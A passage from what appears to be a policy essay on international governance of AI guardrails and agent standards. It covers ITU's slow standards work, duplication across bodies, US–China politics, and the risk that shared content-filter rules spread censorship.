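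Small states have the most to gain from international bodies because they have little influence over large developers. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries are outside existing international AI governance initiatives. Regional forums such as APEC could help some of them pool their expertise. Singapore, which has more expertise than most small states, has worked on a playbook to share its experience with others.

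### Objections and replies

ITU has moved slowly on standards for AI agents. In 2025 it identified the lack of such standards, but it planned its focus group's first meeting for November 2026. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) noted that ITU was starting with "a focus group rather than a rulebook". Between ITU's July announcement and that meeting, Anthropic revised its biology classifier and released a new model with different safeguards.

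This is a good reason not to standardise classifiers internationally. But log formats, agents' credentials and the way software requests permission for a tool call change more slowly, so a standard for them could still be useful even if it took three years to develop. The 2025 ITU report similarly steers standards bodies towards well-established problems.

The US remains a member of the institutes' network but did not take part in the test of agents, and China isn't a member. Camelli and de Mooij expect major powers to compete for influence over standards at the UN, with large companies adding to their leverage. Technical work needs less political agreement than a treaty, and ISO and IEC already bring American and Chinese experts together. Even so, guardrails offer little protection if relations break down. None of the mechanisms Ansari examined was adequate against a state that runs its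 own models.

**Duplication.** Camelli and de Mooij counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. On agents alone, ITU, ETSI, NIST, OWASP, Singapore and China's TC260 have published guidance or started work. The terms of reference for ITU's focus group require it to avoid duplication, and ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) asks the engineers who write internet standards for close coordination. ITU also keeps a shared database of AI standards with ISO, IEC and others, which helps people find overlapping work but doesn't stop it. Giving each task to one body would help more. For instance, the institutes' network could test guardrails and the OECD could publish the results.

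Countries disagree deeply about what speech a filter should block. China requires its services to filter some political speech, and the SAFE report's call for stricter enforcement on social media would worry many defenders of free expression. An international list of banned content could spread the most restrictive country's rules to everyone else.

International bodies can avoid much of this by agreeing on methods and leaving the content of each policy to national law. For example, a standard could specify how to measure false positives without defining hate speech. Testers could then apply the same method to each country's policy and publish how much lawful speech a filter blocks. But a more accurate filter could also help a government censor its critics more effectively, so an international fund for open guardrails would still have to decide which uses to support.
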